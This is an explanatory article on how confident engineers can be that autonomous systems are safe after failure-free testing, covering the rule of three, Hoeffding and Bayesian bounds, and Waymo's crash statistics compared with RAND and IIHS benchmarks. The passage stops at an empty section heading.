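# How sure can we be that an autonomous system is safe when testing finds no failure?

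## What a test without failures shows

Safety validation is the branch of engineering that checks whether an autonomous system, such as a driverless car or an aircraft's collision avoidance software, behaves safely in the conditions it will meet in use. Most of this work is done in simulation, where a crash does no harm. Engineers run the system through many simulated situations, look for failures, and try to estimate how often they would occur in service. A mature system usually passes all or nearly all of these runs, and someone must then decide how strong this evidence of safety is.

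A Stanford AI Lab review of the methods engineers use to search for failures left two questions open. The first was, if testers have looked for failures and found none, "how sure are we that the system is safe?" According to the review, an answer would need algorithms with formal or probabilistic guarantees of convergence. The second was how to find failures efficiently in the most complex scenarios, where many parties interact. The first question has a partial answer that is older than autonomous systems and takes one line of algebra, but it rests on assumptions that are easy to break.

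### The set-up

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem in general terms. A cyber-physical system is software that controls something physical over time. The system under test, such as a car, aircraft system, controller or agent, acts in a simulated environment. The tester can influence the run only through disturbances, such as sensor noise, the weather and the behaviour of other road users. A run lasts many time steps, so the tester supplies a sequence of disturbances. With the system and the environment fixed, that sequence determines how the run goes.

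Some sequences are much more likely than others in real use. A disturbance model represents this as a probability distribution over the sequences. Engineers build it from recorded data or expert judgement, and every probability of failure below depends on it.

The survey deals with black-box testing, in which the tester uses only inputs and observed behaviour. White-box methods reason from the system's internal workings and can sometimes prove that no failure exists. Researchers have verified properties of small neural networks by analysing the weights, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. Black-box testing works on anything that a simulator can run, but it examines only finitely many of the infinitely many possible runs. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) covers both approaches, starting with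 sampling and going on to formal methods such as reachability analysis, which works out all the states that a system could get into.

### Turning a safety requirement into a number

Counting failures requires a definition of failure. Engineers often write the definition in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. In an aviation example from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. If h is the horizontal distance in feet and v is the vertical distance, the requirement is "always not (h < 500 and v < 100)". A run that breaks it contains a near mid-air collision.

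A pass or fail result doesn't show how close a run came to failing. A run in which aircraft miss each other by a foot passes, as does one in which they never come near each other. Robustness measures how far a run stayed from violating the requirement, with negative values for failures. It is calculated from the requirement's formula using a few fixed rules, which *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025) sets out in full for use on electricity grids. Each basic condition contributes its margin. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "always" takes the smallest value over the whole run.

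For the two aircraft, the condition h < 500 has the margin 500 − h and the condition v < 100 has the margin 100 − v. "And" takes the smaller of these, and "not" reverses the sign, which gives the larger of h − 500 and v − 100. Suppose the aircraft are 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically at one moment, then 450 and 180, then 700 and 90. The values are 1,500, 80 and 200. "Always" takes the smallest, so this run has a robustness of 80, which means it passed with 80 feet of vertical separation to spare at the tightest moment. If the vertical gap at that moment had been 70 feet, the value would have been −30 and the run would have failed.

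With such a number, a search algorithm can prefer disturbances that bring the system closer to failure, even while every run still passes. But the formula treats eighty feet of vertical and horizontal distance alike, though eighty feet is most of the vertical requirement and a small part of the horizontal one. Corso and colleagues warn that the quantities with the largest magnitudes can dominate, and that rescaling them requires knowing their ranges, which the tester may not.

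### Three tasks

The survey distinguishes three goals a tester may have. Falsification searches for any disturbance sequence that makes the system fail. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failing sequence that is most probable under the disturbance model. Failure probability estimation tries to compute the chance that a run drawn from the disturbance model ends in failure.

In falsification, which is the search for a counterexample, finding one proves that the system can fail, but finding none shows very little, since a longer or better search might have found one. A counterexample may also be useless in practice if it requires a pedestrian to move in a way no pedestrian would. Searching for the most likely failure avoids this problem and gives engineers something worth fixing. It still leaves the total risk unknown, because a thousand slightly less likely failures may together matter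 far more than the most likely one. Regulators who must accept or reject a system need the probability of failure, or at least an upper bound on it.

Corso and colleagues write that engineers deem a system safe if they have found no failure after adequate exploration of the possible disturbances, or if they have found the failure probability to be below an acceptable threshold. The first criterion depends on what counts as adequate exploration, which can be defined exactly when runs are drawn at random.

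### The rule of three

Monte Carlo testing means running the system on disturbances drawn at random from the disturbance model and counting failures. Let n be the number of runs and p the unknown probability that a run fails. Each run passes with probability 1 − p, so if the runs are independent, all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n.

When p is large, a clean record is a remarkable piece of luck. The tester decides how much luck to allow for, say 5%, and rules out every value of p that would have given a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value left standing solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the 95% upper bound is

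p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and doctors have used it for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urges surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of an operation with no complications, and states it for series of more than 30 patients. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) traces the rule to the exact one-sided confidence limit for a proportion and shows that no other popular method in classical statistics leads to it.

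For a target of 1 failure in 1,000 runs, the exact formula requires 2,995 runs without a failure at 95% confidence and 4,603 at 99%. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes the assessment of software meant to shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility company offered the regulator a statistical demonstration, separate from the licensing process, that the software would fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. Both sides accepted the company's simulator as representative of real demands, and they agreed on a test of 5,000 demands without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence. The target could be that modest because there were other lines of defence if the software failed, including a simple shutdown system that contained no software.

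Corso and colleagues offer a different formula for the same situation, and it leads to a very different number. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far the average of independent results can stray from its true value. In its one-sided form, the inequality needs about 1.5 million clean runs to support 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. (The two-sided form that the survey prints needs about 1.8 million.)

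| Target failure probability | Clean runs needed, exact bound | Clean runs needed, one-sided Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 150 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 1.5 trillion |

Both columns are mathematically correct, but the Hoeffding column requires more testing than necessary. The excess grows as the target gets stricter, because the exact requirement grows as 1/p and the Hoeffding requirement as 1/p². The observed share of failures scatters around the true share p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every p, including p = 0.5, where the standard deviation is greatest, at 0.5/√n. To make that smaller than a small p, n must grow as 1/p². But when p is small, the actual standard deviation is only about √(p/n), which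 drops below p as soon as n exceeds 1/p.

If a system fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n runs without a failure is about e^(−np), but Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of e^(−2np²). With p = 0.001 and 3,000 runs, the true chance is 5% and Hoeffding's limit is 99.4%, which rules out almost nothing. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) attributes the gap to the same shrinking variance, and notes that the exact calculation improves the form of the bound as well as its constant. A team that relied on the survey's inequality could easily conclude that showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take more runs than it could carry out, when 3,000 runs without a failure are enough at 95% confidence.

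Even 1/p is a large number of tests when the target failure probability p is one in a million or one in a billion. This is why road tests require so many miles, and why engineers use importance sampling, which makes failures common in the simulator and then corrects the estimated failure probability to account for this.

### What has to be true for the rule to hold

The derivation multiplied 1 − p by itself n times, which is valid only if the runs are independent. Suppose 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios, each repeated 100 times with trivial changes. If the repeats always agree, the tester has made only 30 observations, and the bound is close to 10% rather than 0.1%. Littlewood and Wright thought independence reasonable for the reactor, because real demands are far apart in time and the system probably keeps no memory of the previous one. They also needed someone to judge correctly whether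 the software had responded properly to each demand. In simulation, getting this right usually depends on whether the written requirement matches what people mean by a failure.

The system must also stay the same from the first run to the last. In practice, a failure during testing leads to a repair, and the repaired software is a new system. One proposal was to repeat the same test from the start, giving no credit for earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright showed that this can be too lenient because it also ignores the earlier failure. Developers who can repeat an unchanged test without limit will eventually pass it, whatever the quality of the software. Starting from no particular opinion about p, Littlewood and Wright calculated how many further demands the repaired software should complete without failure for the same 99% assurance. It needed 6,634 if the original had failed on the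 first demand, and 5,635 if it had failed on demand 1,000. A failure on demand 2,033 required a second test as long as the first, 4,602 demands. Later failures required shorter tests, down to 2,033 demands if the original had failed on the last demand. Their calculation is still generous because it leaves out the possibility that the repair introduces a new and worse fault.

The most damaging assumption to get wrong is probably that the disturbance model matches real conditions. The bound limits how often the system fails on disturbances from the model, but real traffic or weather may differ from it. Suppose that 1% of real situations are of a kind that the model never produces. Clean runs, however many, give no information about those situations, and if the system fails in all of them, the true failure probability is at least 1%, however small the certified figure. Learning how the system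 behaves in them requires evidence from outside the simulator.

### Certificates from held-out samples

Machine-learning researchers derive the same bound in a different way and call it a "probably approximately correct" certificate. The certificate bounds the error rate by a small number ε (the "approximately"), and the procedure that produces it gives a wrong bound with at most a small probability β (the "probably"). To obtain one, a researcher fixes a candidate, tests it on samples that were not used to make it, and counts the errors.

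*Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Dietrich, Madabushi and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to machines with a repeating motion, such as a simple model of a two-legged walker. Its algorithm looks for a set of states such that a walker that starts one stride in the set also starts the next stride in it. The algorithm starts with a guessed set, simulates one stride from each of N random points in it, drops the points whose strides ended outside, and fits a smaller set around the rest. It repeats this until few enough points escape, then tests the final set on N fresh points. If none of them escapes, the certified error rate is 1 − β^(1/N). With β = 0.05 and N = n, this is the same as the rule-of-three formula.

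Dietrich and colleagues chose a far stricter β, one in a billion, which with 2,000 samples gives a bound of 1.03% on the failure probability. The number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, so raising confidence from 95% to 99.9999999% takes about seven times as many runs, whereas lowering the bound by a factor of a thousand takes a thousand times as many.

Their results also show why the fresh batch matters. In one example they set the stopping threshold so low that the algorithm could stop only after a batch in which no point escaped. Yet the bounds from the fresh batches averaged 1.11% over ten trials, which is above the value for a batch with no escapes, so at least some of those batches must have contained escapes. Stopping at the first perfect batch partly selects for lucky batches. Similarly, if engineers tune a driving controller until it passes a fixed set of scenarios,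 its clean record on those scenarios is a product of the tuning and supports no bound. Langford describes the need for fresh data as a game in which the learner must commit to a classifier before seeing any of the test examples.

Such a certificate does not translate directly into a safety guarantee. Dietrich and colleagues draw their points uniformly from the set, so their 1% is 1% of the set's volume. A walker on real ground will not visit the set uniformly, and if it spends much of its time near the edge, it could escape more often than once in a hundred strides. The formula is the same for any distribution, so interpreting its result requires knowing which distribution the samples came from.

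### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% chance of safety

When a test gives a 95% bound of 1 in 1,000 on a system's failure probability, the 95% describes the method used to compute the bound. The failure probability is a fixed number and the runs are random, so if the method is used many times, at least 95% of the bounds will lie above the true value. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the system fails less than once in 1,000 runs, though even specialists write it that way. The survey, for example, presents its Hoeffding bound as the probability that the failure probability exceeds a threshold, as though the failure probability were random, although it is fixed in the theorem.

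Suppose a manufacturer submits 10,000 controllers, each of which fails on average once in 500 runs, twice the permitted rate. Each has about a 0.25% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, so around 25 pass. The method works as intended, since it wrongly passes far fewer than 5% of the controllers, but none of those that pass meets the target.

To state the probability that this particular system is safe, one must first judge how likely it was to be safe before the test. Bayesian statistics expresses that judgment as a prior distribution and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Wright found that if the prior treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, a 99% probability of meeting the reactor target takes 4,602 demands without a failure, against 4,603 in the classical calculation. This close agreement depends entirely on that prior, which is a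 strange one because it gives even odds that the reactor software fails more often than it works.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, showed how much the choice of prior matters, using the example of a contrast agent for X-ray images. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at up to 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. They then started from a prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk was below five times that figure. After the same 167 patients, the 95% upper limit was 0.11%. An analyst can't avoid the choice by using a prior meant to express no opinion, because several such priors are in common use, and after zero events they give upper limits anywhere from 1.8%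 down to almost nothing.

If an autonomous system's previous software has a long safe record, a new release plausibly deserves more trust than 3,000 runs without failure would justify alone. A Bayesian analysis can include that record in the prior, but a developer who is free to choose the prior can use it to get the conclusion he wants. He can't do this with the classical bound, although its meaning is awkward.

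Littlewood and Wright also objected that a bound on p does not show the operator whether the system will get through next year without failing. Under their uniform prior, after n clean runs the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Software that has just passed 4,602 demands therefore has about an 82% chance of passing the next 1,000 and an even chance of passing another 4,602. The test also leaves a 1% chance that the true failure probability is above 1 in 1,000, without showing how far above.

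### Four kinds of guarantee

The Stanford reviewers hoped for "guarantees of convergence". Authors use that phrase and "provably safe" for at least four claims of very different strength.

A formal proof covers every disturbance that the model allows, however unlikely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions, but adds that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. The assumptions include a mathematical model of the world, and if that model is wrong, the proved property may not hold in reality. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal to build AI systems around such proofs, gives a simple way to account for this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in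 reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a run of 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%.

A finite-sample guarantee is a bound that holds with stated confidence after a stated number of runs. The rule of three is the simplest example. Such a guarantee doesn't rule out all failures and has a small chance of being wrong, but it requires no access to the system's internals.

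Any sensible Monte Carlo estimate tends to the true failure probability as the number of runs goes to infinity. An estimate without this property would stay wrong forever, but the property does not limit the error after any particular number of runs. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the estimate is zero. The usual textbook margin of error is also zero, because it is computed from the variation in the data and there is none. Langford considers this the worst fault of the common method, because a zero margin implies complete certainty when the tester has seen no errors and knows least about how rare they are.

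The weakest claim is that a search will eventually find any failure that exists. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks verification methods from 0 to 10 and places those that eventually cover every input at level 6. Methods that also have a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time reach level 8. Methods that give sound bounds on the failure probability, including formal proofs, reach level 9. The paper calls for at least level 8 for a strong guarantee.

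Uniform random search can be guaranteed to find a failure eventually and still be very unlikely to find it in a practical number of runs. Suppose that a test scenario has ten adjustable disturbances, each with a fixed range, and that the system fails only when every one of them lies in a particular tenth of its range. If the search picks each value at random, the probability of finding a failure tends to 1 as the number of runs grows. But the failure region fills only 0.1^10 of the space, or one ten-billionth, so a million runs have a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it. At one run per second, the average wait is more than 300 years. A test can easily have more than ten dimensions. A single disturbance that changes ten times a second has a hundred dimensions after ten seconds, and each additional road user adds more.

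If real disturbances were uniform too, a failure this hard to find would be too rare to worry about, but in actual use it may be far more likely. Suppose each of the ten disturbances falls in its dangerous tenth half of the time, independently of the others, perhaps because heavy rain and dense traffic are normal where the car will drive. The same region then has a probability of 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000, and 3,000 runs drawn from an accurate disturbance model would have roughly a 95% chance of exposing the failure.

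In an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, Corso said that algorithms that test the whole system at once were not yet enough for formal approval. He saw more promise in testing components such as perception separately to learn how each fails, then using that knowledge to raise confidence in the whole system.

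## Driverless cars on public roads

About 3,000 runs without a failure support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, but some software has to meet far stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their work on the limits of testing was prompted by requirements that certain safety-critical systems, such as an airliner's flight controls, fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that target at 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still need more than 300 years.

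Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, expressed the limit as a prediction. The same reasoning that gave the reactor software an even chance of repeating its failure-free record gives software that has run for ten years without failure roughly 1 chance in 10,000 of lasting another 100,000 years. They also considered other evidence, including the trend in failures during debugging, models of redundant components and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining this evidence with testing raises the reliability an assessor can justify, but they concluded that the increase is not nearly enough.

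### RAND's calculation

Driverless cars have an easier target, because the human drivers they would replace kill people fairly often. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, asked how far such cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than people. Crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a run and each death as a failure, and applied the bound for a test without failures:

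n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Google's test fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same calculation for injuries requires only about 4 million miles.

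The figure of 275 million assumes that nobody dies on the way, which is a lot to ask even of a good fleet. One that killed half as often as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of managing it. If m is the number of deaths that human drivers would be expected to cause over the same distance, a fleet no safer than they are has k deaths or fewer with probability

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + m^k/k!).

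If driverless cars were expected to cause 3.00 deaths over a test, the chance of seeing none would be 5%. The chance of seeing at most one death is 5% when 4.74 are expected, and the chance of seeing at most two is 5% when 6.30 are expected. Dividing these numbers by the human death rate per mile gives the distance the cars must drive to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers: 275 million miles with no deaths, 435 million with one and 578 million with two.

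Measuring the death rate precisely takes much longer. The standard error in a count of x deaths is about √x, so an estimate within 20% at 95% confidence needs (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles, but a fleet that really is 20% safer has only an even chance of passing that test. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 11 billion miles.

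Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving the cars before selling them. Their argument is strongest for cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers. A fleet that caused deaths at a fifth of the rate of human drivers would have about a 75% chance of covering 435 million miles with no more than one death, which would be enough to show that it was safer.

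### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has now driven roughly the distance in RAND's headline figure, though it did so by carrying paying passengers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes on surface streets, whoever was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

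The counts below were calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The 95% intervals were calculated from those counts with the exact method for random events, treating the human rate as known.

| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
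| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large, but it could explain some of the results for single cities. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it had none and human drivers would have had about two. A fleet no better than human drivers would also have none about one time in seven.

The improvement also varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have been in 404. The gap was smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 for Waymo and 169 for human drivers. A car cannot do much about a driver who runs into it from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 of the more serious recent crashes and found that many involved bad mistakes by other drivers.

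### The insurers' study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) checked the company's claims for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, while operators of automated cars had to report even scrapes. The researchers therefore read the accounts of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

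Waymo cars without a human driver were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with a known, non-fatal injury, it is 0.19, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.32. Some narrower categories contain very few crashes. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, a ratio of 1.19 with an interval of 0.38 to 3.69, so its cars could be much safer around cyclists than human drivers are, or much more dangerous.

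Both methods show a large overall reduction in crashes and injuries, but their results differ for individual cities. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix, whereas the IIHS rates imply 76% and 81%. Most of the difference comes from the crash rates used for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS uses 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human rate by almost half to allow for unreported injuries. IIHS averages over the whole urban area and does not adjust for unreported injuries. Waymo's treatment of location is probably fairer, since busy streets have more crashes. Still, the choice of benchmark changes the human rate in San Francisco fivefold, and no confidence interval accounts for that difference.

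### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo counts fatal crashes among its serious-injury crashes and does not publish a separate figure. By its definition, there were therefore at most three up to June 2026, unless some are among the cases for which it had not yet obtained a police report. The company says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August after a car struck him and he hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Statistics that ignore fault would include such a death, as they do for human drivers.

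Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving an automated car during the period they studied. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles Waymo drove. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would therefore have had about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

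That human rate, 2.2 per 100 million miles, is twice RAND's. RAND counted deaths on all American roads. IIHS counted every driver involved in a fatal crash and left out freeways. For a company's fleet, counting involved vehicles is the fairer method. As Waymo explains, if two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one in 100. The number of miles needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on which rate the fleet has to beat:

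| Deaths (RAND) or fatal crashes (IIHS) so far | Miles needed to beat RAND's rate | Miles needed to beat the IIHS rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Even with no deaths in 271 million miles, Waymo could not claim to beat RAND's rate. It could claim to beat the IIHS rate with one fatal crash, but would fall just short with two. The IIHS comparison is rough because that rate covers four areas in earlier years. But any claim about deaths depends on one or two crashes and the choice of benchmark, while the claim about injuries is based on 183 crashes, where human drivers would have had about a thousand.

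### Objections to the comparisons

Part of the reduction in injuries is due to empty cars rather than better driving. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had no one in them, so there were fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that the share of crashes that injured someone was 66% for human drivers, 28% for driverless cars and 44% for driverless cars with a passenger. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, as long as robotaxis don't add to traffic. But empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the reduction in injuries, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

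Much of this research also depends on crash accounts written by the companies. Jang had a language model sort the accounts by type of crash. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model, using the company's description, classified only 7 that way. The IIHS researchers also used company accounts to judge the type and severity of crashes. They counted doubtful cases to avoid biasing the results in Waymo's favor. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes they marked as reportable and 16% of the rest.

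Average human crash rates include crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues write that beating such an average does not by itself make a driverless service safe, though it does show what happens when robotaxis replace typical driving. Their result applies only to Waymo, because other companies don't publish comparable mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that current federal data could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

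### Freeways

Both comparisons leave out freeways, where 22% of the human crashes in the IIHS areas happened. Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In spring 2026, its cars began driving into freeway construction zones. The Washington Times (2026) lists one case near Phoenix on April 11, five on April 19, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars. According to the recall report, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone.

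In November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get past a Highway Patrol traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from freeways starting November 11, citing an imminent hazard to public safety. The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt of the year.

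Driving 271 million miles, almost all on city streets, gives little information about how a car behaves at a closed freeway lane. Those miles are a fair sample of future driving only while the cars stay on the same kinds of road. Even on freeways, crash statistics would not have shown that cars were entering closed lanes, because a car can drive between the cones without hitting anything. An analyst would find these events only by counting every entry into a closed lane as a failure, whether or not the car crashed.

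### Starting from partial confidence

RAND's calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. Bayesian statistics can use that knowledge, but as the X-ray contrast agent example showed, the answer may depend mostly on the prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference uses prior knowledge without inventing the parts of the prior that nobody can justify. Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied it to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

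The assessor states one main belief, that with probability θ the car's death rate per mile is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Infinitely many priors agree with this. The method takes the one that gives the least support to the claim under test, which is that the death rate is no higher than some larger value p. If nobody has died, this worst prior has only two points. It puts probability θ exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above p, where the claim is false by the smallest possible margin and clean miles are least able to expose it. After n miles without a death, Bayes' rule then guarantees a confidence of at least

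θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Setting this to 95% and solving for the number of miles gives, very nearly,

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε at a hundredth of that. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is 10% sure needs 476 million. One who is 50% sure needs 273 million, so RAND's figure is about what this method requires for someone who thinks the car is as likely as not to meet the goal. An assessor who is 95% sure needs no test miles, because they are already sure enough.

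The saving therefore comes entirely from the prior, and 90% confidence that a car kills people a hundred times less often than human drivers do is a strong belief to hold before testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple backup system that stops the car safely, uses no machine learning and can be verified by conventional means. They concede that nobody yet knows how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars. The method also limits what testing can show, because an assessor with only this belief can't claim a death rate below ε, however many failure-free miles the car drives.

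After a single death, the formula requires about 1.6 billion miles for the human benchmark instead of 69 million, while the classical requirement rises only from 275 million to 435 million. The formula requires so many more miles because the worst prior now puts its 90% probability at the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible, rather than at ε. Zhao and colleagues set that rate at 1 in 10^15 miles, since tyres and engines fail even when software is perfect. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence for the unsafe alternative. Much of the increase depends on the lowest possible rate, which made no difference before the death. If it were 1 in 10^12 miles, the requirement would be about 920 million.

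For a stricter target of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, Zhao and colleagues calculate that if one death occurs, their method requires 3.88 billion miles of driving and a prior that treats all death rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion. Their figure for the classical approach is 243 million miles, but it relies on an approximation that RAND recommended only for more than 30 deaths. The exact classical requirement is also about 1.15 billion miles.

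### Clusters, updates and incomplete logs

These calculations assume that each mile is independent of the others, but it isn't when many cars running the same software meet the same difficulty. The 13 construction-zone entries in the spring happened on only three dates, an average of more than four per date. If failures come in groups of average size c, a clean record limits the rate of groups, and the upper bound on the rate of individual failures is c times higher. With four failures to a group, 275 million clean miles are only as strong evidence as 69 million would be if failures were independent. Deaths probably cluster much less than construction-zone entries, so the correction matters most for mistakes that every car in the fleet would make at the same place.

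Waymo adds together the miles driven by all its software releases. Researchers commonly do the same when they study safety features such as automatic emergency braking, and Waymo points out that splitting the data would leave too little for firm conclusions. The combined total is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety so far, but it is weaker evidence about the current release, because an update can introduce a fault that no earlier mile could have revealed. Waymo drove about 12 million miles a month between the end of 2024 and June 2026. At that pace, one unchanged release would need almost two years to collect 275 million miles.

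Zhao and colleagues partially defend counting miles driven with older software. If a separate safety system prevents most accidents and stays the same, the overall death rate may stay roughly constant while the driving software changes. They call this a first approximation, since new driving software also changes the situations that the safety system must handle.

They also tested statistical models that project a trend across updates, using 528 occasions over 51 months when control of a Waymo test car passed to its human driver. After correction for past bias, the better models predicted a typical distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next such event. These predictions help a company plan its tests but can't certify a new release, because a model fitted to past data can't show that the latest change made things worse until the next failure happens.

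Other researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference to carry evidence from an old software release to a new one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes one version that assumes the new release is an improvement. That assumption needs its own evidence, since Waymo's cars drove into another freeway closure five months after a recall meant to stop them from doing so.

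Salako and Muhammad study logs that record failures without recording their type. They consider a monitor that watches the driving software and either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two misses. If the log records only the total of four failures, the number of misses could be anywhere from zero to four, and the 95% upper bound on the miss rate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.8 in 10,000.

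Salako and Muhammad found that data with these details missing can produce dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors cautiously assume the worst about what is missing. The reason may be the same effect that made one death weaken the safety claim so much. If an assessor believes that the monitor almost never misses a danger, a recorded miss is strong evidence against that belief, but an unlabelled failure barely weakens it because the failure could have been a false alarm.

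Better logging is hard because someone must decide what the monitor should have done. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented a crash. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened if the car had not braked, and the simulation may be wrong.

### Staged deployment

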